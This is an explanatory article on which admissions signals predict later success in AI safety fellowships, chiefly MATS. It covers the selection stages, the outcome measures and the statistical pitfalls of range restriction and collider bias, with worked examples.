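# What admissions signals predict later success in AI safety research

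## How do AI safety programs choose applicants, and what would show that a signal works?

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, in which an experienced mentor guides each participant through a research project for a few months. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, and offered more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the in-person Astra fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI is piloting a Safety Fellowship over almost the same months, and Anthropic has a Fellows Program. Places are scarce. In fall 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. MATS, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London, accepts about 4–7%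 of applicants.

AI safety programs choose applicants using admissions signals, which are anything the programs know about an applicant before admission and use to judge them, such as a publication, a test score or a referee's opinion. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the easiest place to study how well these signals work because it has the most data. Its fellows work with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and universities for 10 to 12 weeks, and many stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS counted 631 alumni by August 2026. Its summer 2026 cohort is numbered 10.0, and the four before it are 6.0 to 9.0.

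Most of the public detail about MATS admissions comes from *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis*, a set of 31 linked analyses dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and is hosted outside MATS's website.

### The three stages of cohort 10.0

MATS divides its places among streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. In cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 every stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added a partial central review in 9.0 and made the review fully central in 10.0. The counts below come from part B1 of the analysis, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

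| Point reached in cohort 10.0 | Applicants | Share of all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3 (stream review) | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from a stream, such as an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The analysis repeatedly gives "about 600" as the number of applicants who reached stream review, but that figure fits only the empirical track, where 638 reached it.

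Stage 1 was a light filter. Applicants filled in a form describing their background, experience and motivation, and picked one or more tracks: Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory, or Compute Infrastructure. MATS had shortened the form so that most people finished it in one to two hours. A large language model (LLM) then screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar and made non-binding recommendations about which streams might suit which applicants.

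Stage 2 did most of the cutting. An LLM graded each application against rubrics, and for the empirical track, which three quarters of applicants had chosen, MATS combined the grades into a single number, the application composite. Part A, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, gives the formula:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The research skills score is multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. For example, an applicant who scores 4 out of 4 on research skills in an adjacent field, 2.7 on technical execution and 3 on soft skills has a composite score of 0.50 × (4 × 0.85) + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3, or about 3.1. If the same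 research record counted as distant, the composite would drop to 2.6, close to the average of 2.46 among empirical applicants at Stage 3. MATS chose the weights by judgment rather than by fitting them to data, according to part A3, *Are the composite weights right?* The policy tracks used a different rubric, with analytical communication in place of technical execution.

MATS also collected signals at Stage 2 that it did not include in the composite. Part A2, *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, lists a programming test from the company CodeSignal; a test of research taste, the sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing; previous involvement in AI safety; and an exercise in ranking AI risks by priority. Applicants also named up to two referees.

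At Stage 3, applicants applied to particular streams. Mentors could now read references, hold interviews and set work tests, including one that Anthropic had designed. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. Those near the top received offers, and the other 63 went on a waitlist. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who had chosen the empirical track, some alongside other tracks, so evidence from MATS is mostly about empirical machine-learning research.

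MATS also advanced some applicants to Stage 3 by routes other than the composite. Part A4, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, reports that MATS advanced 14 people for a CodeSignal score in the top 10% and 133 on the LLM's stream recommendations. One mentor, Neel Nanda, runs his own parallel selection process. Fourteen of his trainees failed Stage 2, but eight of them still ended up on a ranked list, mostly through his process.

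### What MATS asks for in its latest rounds

MATS changed the process again for autumn 2026, the cohort now under way, expanding the choice to seven tracks with additions including biosecurity and the founding of new organizations. The general application still takes one to two hours. Applicants who pass it take standardized assessments for certain tracks and apply to streams, which may then require interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples. MATS sends its own questionnaire directly to referees instead of asking for letters. It forbids applicants from using an LLM for any part of the application unless a test explicitly allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule.

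For winter 2027, applications closed on 6 September and offers are due in early to mid-November. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, streams rank applicants and applicants rank streams. A matching process combines these rankings, and each successful applicant gets a single offer.

These steps take applicants a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 22 hours on an application to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on the stream applications, 2 on CodeSignal and 3 on a work test. MATS describes its Stage 2 assessments as covering "the skills most predictive of success", so it is fair to ask MATS whether those hours of work reveal anything about research ability.

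### Predicting admission and predicting performance

To say that an admissions signal works is to make a claim about how people do once they are in the program. Much of the available evidence is about who gets in, which is easy to mistake for evidence about how they do later.

If reviewers prefer applicants with high coding scores, those scores will predict admission even if programming speed has nothing to do with research. A signal works if it has predictive validity, meaning that people who scored higher on it at application do better later, by some measure that does not itself depend on the signal.

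In MATS cohort 9.0, CodeSignal scores predicted admission much better than they predicted mentors' ratings of fellows. Part C1, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, reports that an applicant with an offer outscored an applicant without one 78% of the time in that cohort, when the score was still an input to selection. The mentor evaluation is the average of mentors' ratings of their fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. Among the 71 fellows in the cohort with both a test score and a mentor evaluation, the two had almost no relation (a correlation of +0.02). From the admission figure alone, MATS could easily have concluded that the test worked.

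It is easy to make the same mistake with references. In cohort 10.0, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who had none, according to part B4, *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* This shows that streams favor such applicants, or favor something that tends to come with having such a referee. The composite's association with rankings is harder to interpret, because MATS created part of it by using the composite to help decide which applicants streams could consider.

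Admission can be a useful proxy for later success if mentors judge applicants well. Mentors have often read essays and references and held an interview before ranking an applicant, so an easily collected early signal that agrees with their rankings could at least save them reading. But whether mentors' choices track later performance itself needs evidence.

Because of this distinction, much of the MATS material does not count as evidence of validity. Seventeen of the 31 analyses cover only cohort 10.0, and as of May 2026 no mentor had evaluated a fellow from that cohort. Except for a comparison with Anthropic's work test, those 17 can only describe the selection process. The evidence on performance comes from earlier cohorts, which MATS selected under earlier rules. It also covers only admitted fellows, which can by itself weaken a correlation (range restriction).

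### Four statistics

A correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 through 0 (no association) to +1. The usual version, r, is calculated from the values themselves. Spearman's ρ uses their ranks, which suits ratings and test scores with uneven scales. For example, if five fellows place in the order A, B, C, D, E on a test and their mentors later rank them B, A, C, E, D, two neighboring pairs have swapped and ρ is 0.8. If the mentors' order were the exact reverse of the test's, ρ would be −1.

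AUC ("area under the curve") suits outcomes with two values, such as admitted or rejected. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two admitted applicants scored 9 and 5, and three rejected applicants scored 7, 4 and 2. The admitted applicant scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. People often misread AUC as the share of applicants that a test classifies correctly.

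R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for. For example, if four fellows have mentor ratings of 6, 7, 8 and 9, their squared distances from the average of 7.5 add up to 5. If the last two had published before applying and the first two had not, we can predict each fellow's rating from their group's average, 6.5 or 8.5, and the squared errors add up to 1. Publication history then accounts for four fifths of the variation, so R² is 0.8. Real values are far lower. With one predictor, R² is the square of the correlation r, so a predictor with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation.

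Adding a predictor raises R² even if the predictor is useless, which is a problem in small samples. Nine columns of random numbers, fitted to the ratings of 55 fellows, would on average reach an R² of about 0.17. Adjusted R² corrects for this by penalizing the number of predictors, and can fall below zero.

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result, using a procedure that captures the true value 95 times in 100. Of the 14 people whom MATS advanced for their CodeSignal scores, streams ranked five, or 36%. Because the sample is so small, the interval is wide, from 16% to 61%. In cohort 9.0, the correlation between CodeSignal scores and mentor evaluations was +0.02. The MATS analysis gives no interval for it, but with 71 fellows the standard approximation is roughly −0.21 to +0.25. A strong relation among those fellows therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one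 in either direction remains possible.

### How far to trust the MATS analysis

The analysis is probably an internal MATS document. Whoever produced it had access to MATS's application records, mentor evaluations and alumni survey, and a person credited in its notes with a check has the same first name as the staff member who MATS says runs the application process. MATS does not appear to have acknowledged the analysis publicly, and nothing suggests that outsiders reviewed it.

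An AI coding assistant apparently did much of the writing. The methods note to part A1, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, refers to a "project memory" and to a file named CLAUDE.md, the standard name for the file of instructions that users give to Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. This may explain why the commentary and tables sometimes disagree, which is the most troublesome feature of the analysis.

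The worst case concerns a headline result. According to the commentary in part C2, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application features explain less than 25% of the variation in mentor evaluations in every cohort. The table above it lists 8% for cohort 7.0, 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0. The under-25% figure seems to have been carried over from an older MATS summary of cohort 8.0. Adjusting for chance fit might well bring the two higher values below 25%, but the analysis doesn't include that adjustment.

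The other errors are smaller and don't lean in any one direction. The commentary in part C7, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, describes the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree as growing, but in the table it falls from 44% in cohort 6.0 to 35% in cohort 10.0. The table is also flawed, since its shares for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%. Part B4 lists government and policy referees among those with a negative association with ranking, but its own table gives them a figure of +3.9 percentage points. Part A claims that applicants in the bottom three fifths by composite "essentially never" reached Stage 3, which is hard to reconcile with the 16%, 30% and 31% in part A1, although some of these applicants may have reached it through other tracks.

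Sample sizes are also inconsistent. The regressions on mentor evaluations cover 57, 67 and 55 fellows in part C2, but 37, 58 and 55 in the overview of Part C, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*. The number of empirical applicants at Stage 3 is 638 in one place and 791 in another. Some of the inconsistency comes from differing definitions, since the count of 791 includes everyone in the empirical pool who submitted a stream application.

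Where the commentary and a table conflict, the table is more reliable, because its numbers presumably came from code run on the records, and the commentary was written later to explain them. The analysis also reports its own errors, such as a software bug that had emptied the ranking and CodeSignal columns unnoticed, and a fault in the 10.0 application form that swapped two panels of questions. Still, nobody without the application records can recompute the tables. The analysis also tests dozens of signals without correcting for the number of tests, and on average one useless signal in twenty will pass a 95% test by luck. Its stated safeguard is replication across cohorts, so a result from a single cohort, based on 50 to 70 fellows, deserves little weight.

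## What counts as later success, and how well is it measured?

MATS keeps three records of how its fellows do after admission: mentors' evaluations, reviewers' scores for a research plan each fellow writes during the program, and a count of later publications. The plan scores correlate only very weakly with either the evaluations or the publications, so a signal that predicts one kind of success could easily fail to predict another.

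### Mentor evaluations

MATS calls these evaluations "the right benchmark" for selecting fellows who will perform well. Their strengths are that the mentor knows the field and has watched the fellow work throughout the program. But the mentor also chose the fellow, usually after reading about their past work. A mentor who was impressed by a fellow's publications at the start may still be impressed at the end, however the research went. Publications would then correlate with evaluations even if they predicted nothing about the research, a problem personnel psychologists call criterion contamination.

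Two of the four dimensions, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, also depend heavily on what a fellow brought to the program. Someone who arrives after two years of reading about AI safety could score well on both before running any experiments.

The scores are also close together. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average scores between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, and the middle half of fellows in cohort 9.0 scored between 6.75 and 8.25. A mentor who habitually scores one point higher than their colleagues would move the median fellow into the top quarter in any of these cohorts. MATS cannot easily correct for generous mentors, because it has roughly 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and many mentors probably rate only one or two people.

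### Do mentors rate four qualities or one?

MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the four ratings that captures as much of the variation among fellows as possible. This combination would capture about 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. It captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, with between 76 and 106 fellows in each. The four ratings have similar weights, so the combination is close to a plain average. Shares of this size imply a typical correlation of about 0.5 or 0.6 between any two ratings.

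MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person influences their ratings of particular qualities. For example, a mentor who is delighted with a fellow's experiments may rate the fellow's AI safety knowledge highly without having thought much about it.

However, the same figures could reflect real all-round ability. People who learn quickly tend to get good at several things, and a fellow who understands the field better will probably choose better experiments. Mentors who rate generously would also produce this pattern, by raising all four ratings at once.

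To separate these explanations, MATS could have two mentors rate the same fellows independently. If fellows differ in all-round ability, one mentor's rating of research execution should predict the other mentor's rating of domain skill. If the pattern comes from a halo effect or mentors' generosity, each mentor's ratings of different skills should correlate with each other, but much less with the other mentor's ratings. Some fellows have more than one evaluation, but MATS averaged these before running the analysis.

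MATS goes too far in concluding that predicting the average is essentially the same as predicting any one of the four ratings, since 31–40% of the variation lies outside the main factor. The next component accounts for 21–23% in every cohort, although the commentary puts it at 10–15%. An even split of the remaining variation among the other three components would give each only 10–13%, so mentors may be making a second distinction, perhaps between technical skill and commitment to AI safety. A coding test could then predict research execution and still look useless when MATS compares it with the average.

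### Research-plan scores

In their research plans, fellows have typically explained which AI risk motivates their project, how the research would reduce it and what they intend to do. In the winter 2023–24 program, MATS had alumni grade the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. The grades can matter because MATS chose fellows for the extension that followed based on the quality of their plans, their mentors' endorsements and their success in raising independent funding.

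Fellows don't all put the same effort into the plan, though. In summer 2023, some neglected it because they did not want an extension or already had funding, and some mentors told fellows to put their research first. A fellow with an excellent project could therefore get a poor score.

MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares scores on the plans, which MATS abbreviates as SRP and FRP, with mentor evaluations and publications. The rank correlation between plan scores and mentor evaluations was +0.23 among 72 fellows in cohort 7.0, +0.11 among 98 in cohort 8.0 and +0.06 among 86 in cohort 9.0. The correlations of plan scores with having published and with the number of publications were all between −0.04 and +0.08.

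The samples are too small to establish a trend, though MATS describes the agreement with mentors as decreasing and notes that it was weakest in cohort 9.0, which used a new and more ambitious scoring rubric. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.44 for cohort 7.0 and from about −0.15 to 0.27 for cohort 9.0, so chance could easily account for the difference. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25.

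Such weak agreement has two main possible explanations. Reviewers and mentors may value different things. For example, one group may look for a convincing argument that a project reduces risk, while the other looks for well-run experiments. Or both groups may be judging the same quality, but with so much random error that their scores hardly agree. MATS considers both possibilities, and a standard formula helps to choose between them.

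### How an unreliable outcome hides a good signal

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from random error. One way to estimate it is to measure everyone twice, independently, and correlate the results. Low reliability weakens every correlation that the measure enters into, which statisticians call attenuation:

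observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal × reliability of outcome)

Programs have to use admissions signals as they are, errors included, so the reliability of the outcome measure matters most. If a signal has a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of fellows' research, and two mentors' ratings of the same fellows also correlate at 0.5, the signal's correlation with one mentor's ratings would be 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35. The signal would appear to account for 12.5% of the variation in research quality when it really accounts for 25%. Even a signal that predicted research quality perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with one mentor's ratings.

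The agreement of 0.5 is only an illustration. MATS's four ratings agree with one another fairly well, but the same mentor gives all four, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are reliable.

If research plan scores and mentor evaluations measured the same quality, their true correlation would be 1, and only random error could lower the observed correlation to 0.13. If mentor evaluations have a reliability of 0.5, the formula implies that plan scores would then have a reliability of only about 0.03. Even with a correlation of 0.25, the top of the interval, their reliability would be only about 0.13. So either the plan scores are almost entirely noise or, more plausibly, reviewers and mentors are largely judging different things. If they are judging different things, there is no single ranking of fellows by "success" for MATS to predict, and it has to decide which kind of success it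 wants.

Attenuation from unreliable measurement is unlikely to explain a correlation near zero. Correcting for a reliability of 0.5 would raise the correlation between CodeSignal scores and mentor evaluations in cohort 9.0 only from +0.02 to +0.03. The correction also assumes that errors are random. If mentors' errors favor people with impressive applications, the observed correlation will be too high instead of too low.

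### Publications

Publications are a useful measure because other people can check them and a fellow's mentor doesn't decide alone whether a paper counts. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports how many fellows in each cohort had at least one tracked paper. MATS lists some fellows under numbers ending in .1, which appear to denote the extension, and the table below lists these fellows separately.

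| Cohort | Main program only | Stayed for extension | All fellows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 54% of 26 | 76% of 25 | 65% |
| 6 | 62% of 42 | 94% of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | 70% of 27 | 80% of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | 48% of 21 | 63% of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | 14% of 87 | none listed | 14% |

Cohort 9.0's 14% is probably low because its fellows had had little time to publish. MATS estimates about six months, compared with about two years for cohort 6.0. The cohort's results also lack an extension group. Fellows do much of their writing-up during the extension, and cohort 9.0's had presumably not finished. Mentors didn't rate the cohort as weaker. 40% of its fellows had an evaluation of 8 or more, compared with 22–33% in the three cohorts before it.

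These data cannot rule out a real decline beyond what the difference in time explains. MATS could check by counting only the papers that each cohort publishes within a fixed period after finishing, such as 18 months. Comparing fellows only with others in their own cohort also avoids most of the problem, but in cohort 9.0 that means comparing 12 people who had published with 75 who hadn't, which mostly measures how quickly they published.

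The MATS extension also makes publication less independent of mentors' opinions than it looks. MATS has used mentors' endorsements to decide who gets the extension, which provides more months of support. In cohort 6, 94% of those who stayed for the extension had published, compared with 62% of those who left.

Citations take even longer to build up than papers, which limits their use as a measure of quality. The average citation count was 33 for cohort 6.0 and 0.9 for cohort 8.0. A few papers can also dominate an average. Cohort 9.0 averaged 2.2 citations, more than cohort 8.0, although a much smaller share of its fellows had published. A famous mentor's name on a paper may also attract citations that are weak evidence of the fellow's own ability.

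Team authorship makes both counts harder to interpret. A simple count gives the fifth author of a paper as much credit as the first, and someone who joins a large, well-organized project may be listed on many papers without showing that they could lead one.

Some valuable work never becomes a paper. A fellow might test unreleased models for a government, build monitoring tools inside an AI company, advise on legislation or start an organization. If success is measured by counting papers, a fellow hired straight out of the program to do confidential safety work at a company would count as a failure. Mentors also differ in how much they want papers, and some encourage fellows to change direction often to develop better research taste. MATS's alumni survey records other outcomes, such as employment and funding, but MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond.

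### What other programs record

Other programs' outcomes are even harder to use for judging an admissions signal. ARENA, a five-week course in London on machine-learning skills for AI safety, measures outcomes mainly through surveys at the start and end. ARENA reported that participants' average self-rated competence rose during the May–June 2026 course from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models.

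Self-ratings depend on people's standards as well as their skills. This group rated its initial skills lower than the previous group had rated its own, even though it was ARENA's most academically senior intake and came from its most competitive application round. ARENA suggests that the group's many doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. Judging admissions by these ratings might lead ARENA to admit fewer of these researchers.

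Enjoyment is an even weaker measure of research ability. ARENA reports average enjoyment of 8.9 out of 10 for the autumn 2025 course, 9.7 for its early 2026 course and 8.8 for that summer's, when participants slept without air conditioning during heatwaves. The summer report also counts six of the 26 participants as having full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had their offers before the course began.

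LASR Labs, a 13-week research program in London, has the opposite problem from cohort 9.0 of MATS, because almost everyone who finishes should have a paper. Each team of three or four writes one, so having a paper varies too little among participants to correlate with admissions signals. LASR Labs also reports acceptances, including three papers at the main conference of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning venue. Acceptance separates stronger papers from weaker ones, but teammates share the result, so it doesn't distinguish between stronger and weaker researchers on the same team.

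Anthropic's fellowship also aims for a public output, usually a paper, after four months of full-time research. In its call for applications due by January 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in "our previous cohorts" had produced papers. In a version of the call on the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* page, the same figure describes only "one of our earlier cohorts". It is unclear whether "produced" includes unfinished drafts or papers that no venue has accepted, so the figure is hard to compare with MATS's 59–77% for cohorts 5 to 8.

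Anthropic also reports hiring over 35% of past fellows to work full-time on AI safety. A job offer is useful evidence of a fellow's ability because the employer has seen their work and bears the consequences of a bad hire. But hiring also depends on vacancies and on whether the fellow wants the job.

Simple totals are the measure furthest from individual performance. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, had counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports by November 2025. These figures show how much activity it generates but not which participants did well.

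### A few fellows may account for most of the impact

MATS staff have said they find it plausible that one to five members of a cohort produce most of its impact, and that this is one reason their application process is demanding. MATS has not published measurements that establish this judgment. If it is even roughly right, average outcomes are a poor guide to whether selection works.

In a hypothetical cohort of 100, 95 fellows each contribute one unit of value and five contribute 50 each. The five account for 250 of the 345 units, or 72%. Better selection that made each of the other 95 fellows 10% more productive would add 9.5 units, while replacing one of them with a fellow who contributes 50 would add 49.

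That replacement would barely change the usual statistics. Mentors' scores stop at 10, so someone who contributes 50 times as much as a colleague may score only two points more. Spearman's ρ uses only people's rank order, not how far apart they are, and a yes-or-no measure of publication counts a minor workshop paper the same as the founding paper of a new research area. A signal could therefore correlate weakly with mentor evaluations and still be good at finding exceptional people, or correlate strongly and be no help in finding them.

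Testing a signal directly on exceptional fellows is hard because there are so few of them. If a worthless signal splits the imaginary cohort into a top half and a bottom half, at least four of the five exceptional fellows will land in the same half more than a third of the time. MATS would need to combine many cohorts to tell such a signal from a useful one. It would also need an early way to recognize exceptional work. A mentor evaluation of 8 or more is much too common to identify it, since between 22% and 40% of fellows received one.

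## Why can a useful signal look useless among the people who were admitted?

A program sees how well its fellows do but seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done. Its fellows are also similar in the qualities that got them in, so those qualities can't explain much of why some fellows do better than others. Among professional basketball players, for example, height has little to do with pay, yet teams are right to look for tall players. The same problem is central to the dispute over the GRE, a standardized test for graduate school admission.

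### Range restriction

Suppose that a signal has a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and that a program admits the top 5% on this signal alone. Both follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 1. We can then split performance into two unrelated parts:

performance = 0.50 × signal + everything else

Among all applicants, the signal contributes 0.50² = 0.25 of the variance (the SD squared) in performance, and everything else contributes 0.75.

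The top 5% of a bell curve lies above 1.645, and the average in that group is 2.063. For a group cut off in this way, the variance of the signal is

1 + cutoff × average − average² = 1 + 1.645 × 2.063 − 2.063² = 0.138

The SD of the signal among the people admitted has fallen from 1 to √0.138, or 0.37. The signal now contributes 0.25 × 0.138 = 0.0345 of the variance in performance, while everything else still contributes 0.75 because the program didn't select on it. The signal's share of the variance is 0.0345 / 0.7845, or 4.4%, and its correlation with performance is the square root of that, 0.21.

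With 70 fellows, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.21 runs from about −0.03 to 0.42. A study of this size would detect such a correlation only about 40% of the time. Yet the signal is very useful for selection, because the people it picks perform on average one standard deviation better than the typical applicant.

Selecting people on a signal can lower correlations substantially even in programs that aren't very selective. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) calculate in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* that admitting the top half on a signal reduces a correlation of 0.50 to 0.33.

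### Collider bias

Most programs use several signals and let strength on one make up for weakness on another. An applicant with a poor coding score might get in because of an outstanding publication record, while one with few publications needs an excellent coding score. Among the people admitted, those with higher coding scores therefore tend to have weaker publication records, even if coding scores and publication records are unrelated among applicants. Statisticians call this collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from the two signals meet at admission.

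Suppose two unrelated signals, A and B, each have a correlation of 0.30 with performance. The program adds them and admits the top 5% of applicants by that sum. Each signal has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.707, with the sum, and the sum has a correlation of (0.30 + 0.30)/√2, or 0.424, with performance.

As before, selection leaves the sum with 0.138 of its original variance, so it loses 0.862. Everything correlated with the sum loses variance too, and pairs of variables lose covariance (the amount by which they vary together, which equals the correlation when both SDs are 1):

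new variance of X = 1 − (correlation of X with sum)² × 0.862

new covariance of X and Y = old covariance − (correlation of X with sum) × (correlation of Y with sum) × 0.862

| | All applicants | Admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of A, and of B | 1 | 1 − 0.707² × 0.862 = 0.569 |
| Variance of performance | 1 | 1 − 0.424² × 0.862 = 0.845 |
| Covariance of A and B | 0 | 0 − 0.707² × 0.862 = −0.431 |
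| Covariance of A and performance | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.707 × 0.424 × 0.862 = 0.041 |
| Correlation of A and B | 0 | −0.431 / 0.569 = −0.76 |
| Correlation of A and performance | 0.30 | 0.041 / √(0.569 × 0.845) = 0.06 |

Range restriction explains only a small part of the fall from 0.30 to 0.06. The SD of A among fellows is still 0.75, and that narrower spread alone would lower the correlation only to 0.23. The correlation falls the rest of the way because fellows who are strong on A tend to be weak on B, so the effects of the two nearly cancel out. A program would need over 2,000 fellows, more than three times as many as MATS has ever trained, to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06.

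A regression that includes both signals would avoid the bias, because it compares fellows who have the same score on B. But with 70 fellows, the estimate for each signal would have a standard error of about 0.22, which is too large for the estimate to be much use. The program would also need a record of B, which it probably doesn't have if B is a mentor's impression from an interview.

Collider bias can even reverse a correlation. If A had a correlation of 0.10 with performance and B had 0.50, the same admission rule would give A a correlation of about −0.23 among those admitted. A would seem to predict worse performance, although it weakly predicts better performance among all applicants. The program's mistake would be giving A as much weight as B.

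Sackett and colleagues describe a real case of such a reversal. Medical and dental schools in Belgium admitted about 30% of applicants on a composite that included tests of cognitive ability and science knowledge. Among the 1,787 students who got in, cognitive ability correlated −0.07 with grades in science courses. After they corrected for the selection, that correlation was +0.16, and the correlation between the two tests rose from 0.13 to 0.46. A trade-off of this kind could also have hidden some of the value of CodeSignal scores in MATS cohort 9.0, when the scores still counted toward admission.

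How a program combines its signals affects how much it can later learn about them. In the same researchers' simulation, two signals that correlated at 0.50 among applicants correlated at only 0.05 among people admitted on the sum of the two. The correlation was 0.35 when the simulated program admitted the same share of applicants by setting a minimum on one signal and then on the other. Separate minimums don't let applicants make up for a weakness on one signal with strength on another. The application composite that MATS used in cohort 10.0 does allow this, so its signals may be particularly hard to evaluate once mentors have rated that cohort.

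### Two student fellowships

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its university groups run introductory fellowships of readings and discussions. Two of these groups have tested whether their admissions scores worked.

Yale's group interviewed applicants, scored them from 1 to 5 on six criteria and admitted roughly the top 15. It began to doubt the scores after a couple of people who barely got in became some of its most engaged members. It then ranked the fellows in four fellowships by their later engagement, from those who dropped out to those who became president of the group, and compared the rankings with the interview scores.

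| Yale fellowship | Interviewed | Spearman's ρ | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The group concluded that its scoring had failed, and tentatively advised other groups not to be selective if they had enough room. Commenters objected that the group had looked only at people it admitted. The group replied that it had admitted most of the people it interviewed for the spring fellowships.

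If interview scores had a correlation of 0.50 with engagement among everyone interviewed, the correlation among those admitted would be about 0.37 with 15 of 22 people admitted, and about 0.30 with 15 of 40. Assuming 15 fellows each time, the four results average −0.05, with an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.25. So range restriction probably isn't hiding a strong relation. But a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.2 among the fellows, which Yale's data can't rule out.

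The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) scored applicants on a written application and a group interview. In the interview, a facilitator watched four to six applicants discuss an article, an estimation problem and a moral trade-off. The group rejected about 60% of applicants. Unlike Yale's group, it also recorded whether rejected applicants engaged with the group during the term, for example by attending a social event or joining the committee.

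Among all applicants, LSE's group found that being admitted was associated with a 35% greater chance of engaging. Admission accounted for about a tenth of the variation in engagement, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. Because the group admitted people based on their scores, admission is a crude version of the score, so this looks like a moderate association between scores and engagement. Among the fellows alone, total scores had no relation to engagement, just as at Yale. Range restriction would produce this difference between applicants and fellows.

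However, the fellowship itself may have made people more engaged. LSE's group doubts this, because admission was no longer associated with engagement once the group controlled for applicants' scores. But the scores largely determined who got in, so it is hard to separate the fellowship's effect from the differences between applicants that the scores measured.

LSE's scores were better at predicting overall performance, which also included how well fellows contributed to discussions. The correlation among fellows was about 0.6, nearly all of it due to the interview, which closely resembled the discussions that facilitators later judged. The group also reported that R² rose from 0.35 to 0.69 when it entered the interview and five written criteria separately, and suggested relying almost entirely on the interview. But the significance levels imply that the regression covered only about ten fellows.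 With so few people, six predictors unrelated to performance would reach an R² of about 0.67 on average, so the increase is not evidence for changing the weights.

### Correcting the correlation

If a program knows how widely a signal varied among all its applicants, it can try to undo the effect of range restriction. The usual formula, known as Thorndike's Case 2, appears in RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*:

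R = r × (S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × (S/s)²)

Here r is the correlation among the people admitted, s is the signal's SD among them, S is its SD among all applicants, and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. In the example where the program admitted the top 5% on a single signal, S/s is 1/0.37, or about 2.7, and the formula raises the correlation from 0.21 to 0.50. The correction removes a bias but adds no information beyond the data on the 70 fellows, and it widens the interval to about −0.07 to 0.78.

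According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the formula is valid only if performance rises in a straight line with the signal, with equal scatter around the line at every level, and the program selected on that signal alone.

When these conditions roughly hold, the formula can work well. Wiberg and Sundström (2009), in *A comparison of two approaches to correction of restriction of range*, tested it on 2,254 learner drivers in Sweden who took the practical driving test whether or not they had passed the theory test. Among all of them, theory scores had a correlation of −0.28 with the number of driving faults. Among the 1,535 who had passed the theory test, the correlation was −0.12, and the formula corrected it to −0.24.

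With several signals, the formula can correct far too little. In the two-signal example above, it raises 0.06 to only 0.08, when the true figure is 0.30. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) recommends a multivariate correction for such cases. It requires the correlations among the signals, both for all applicants and for those admitted. MATS could calculate these for the scores it records, but not for mentors' unrecorded impressions.

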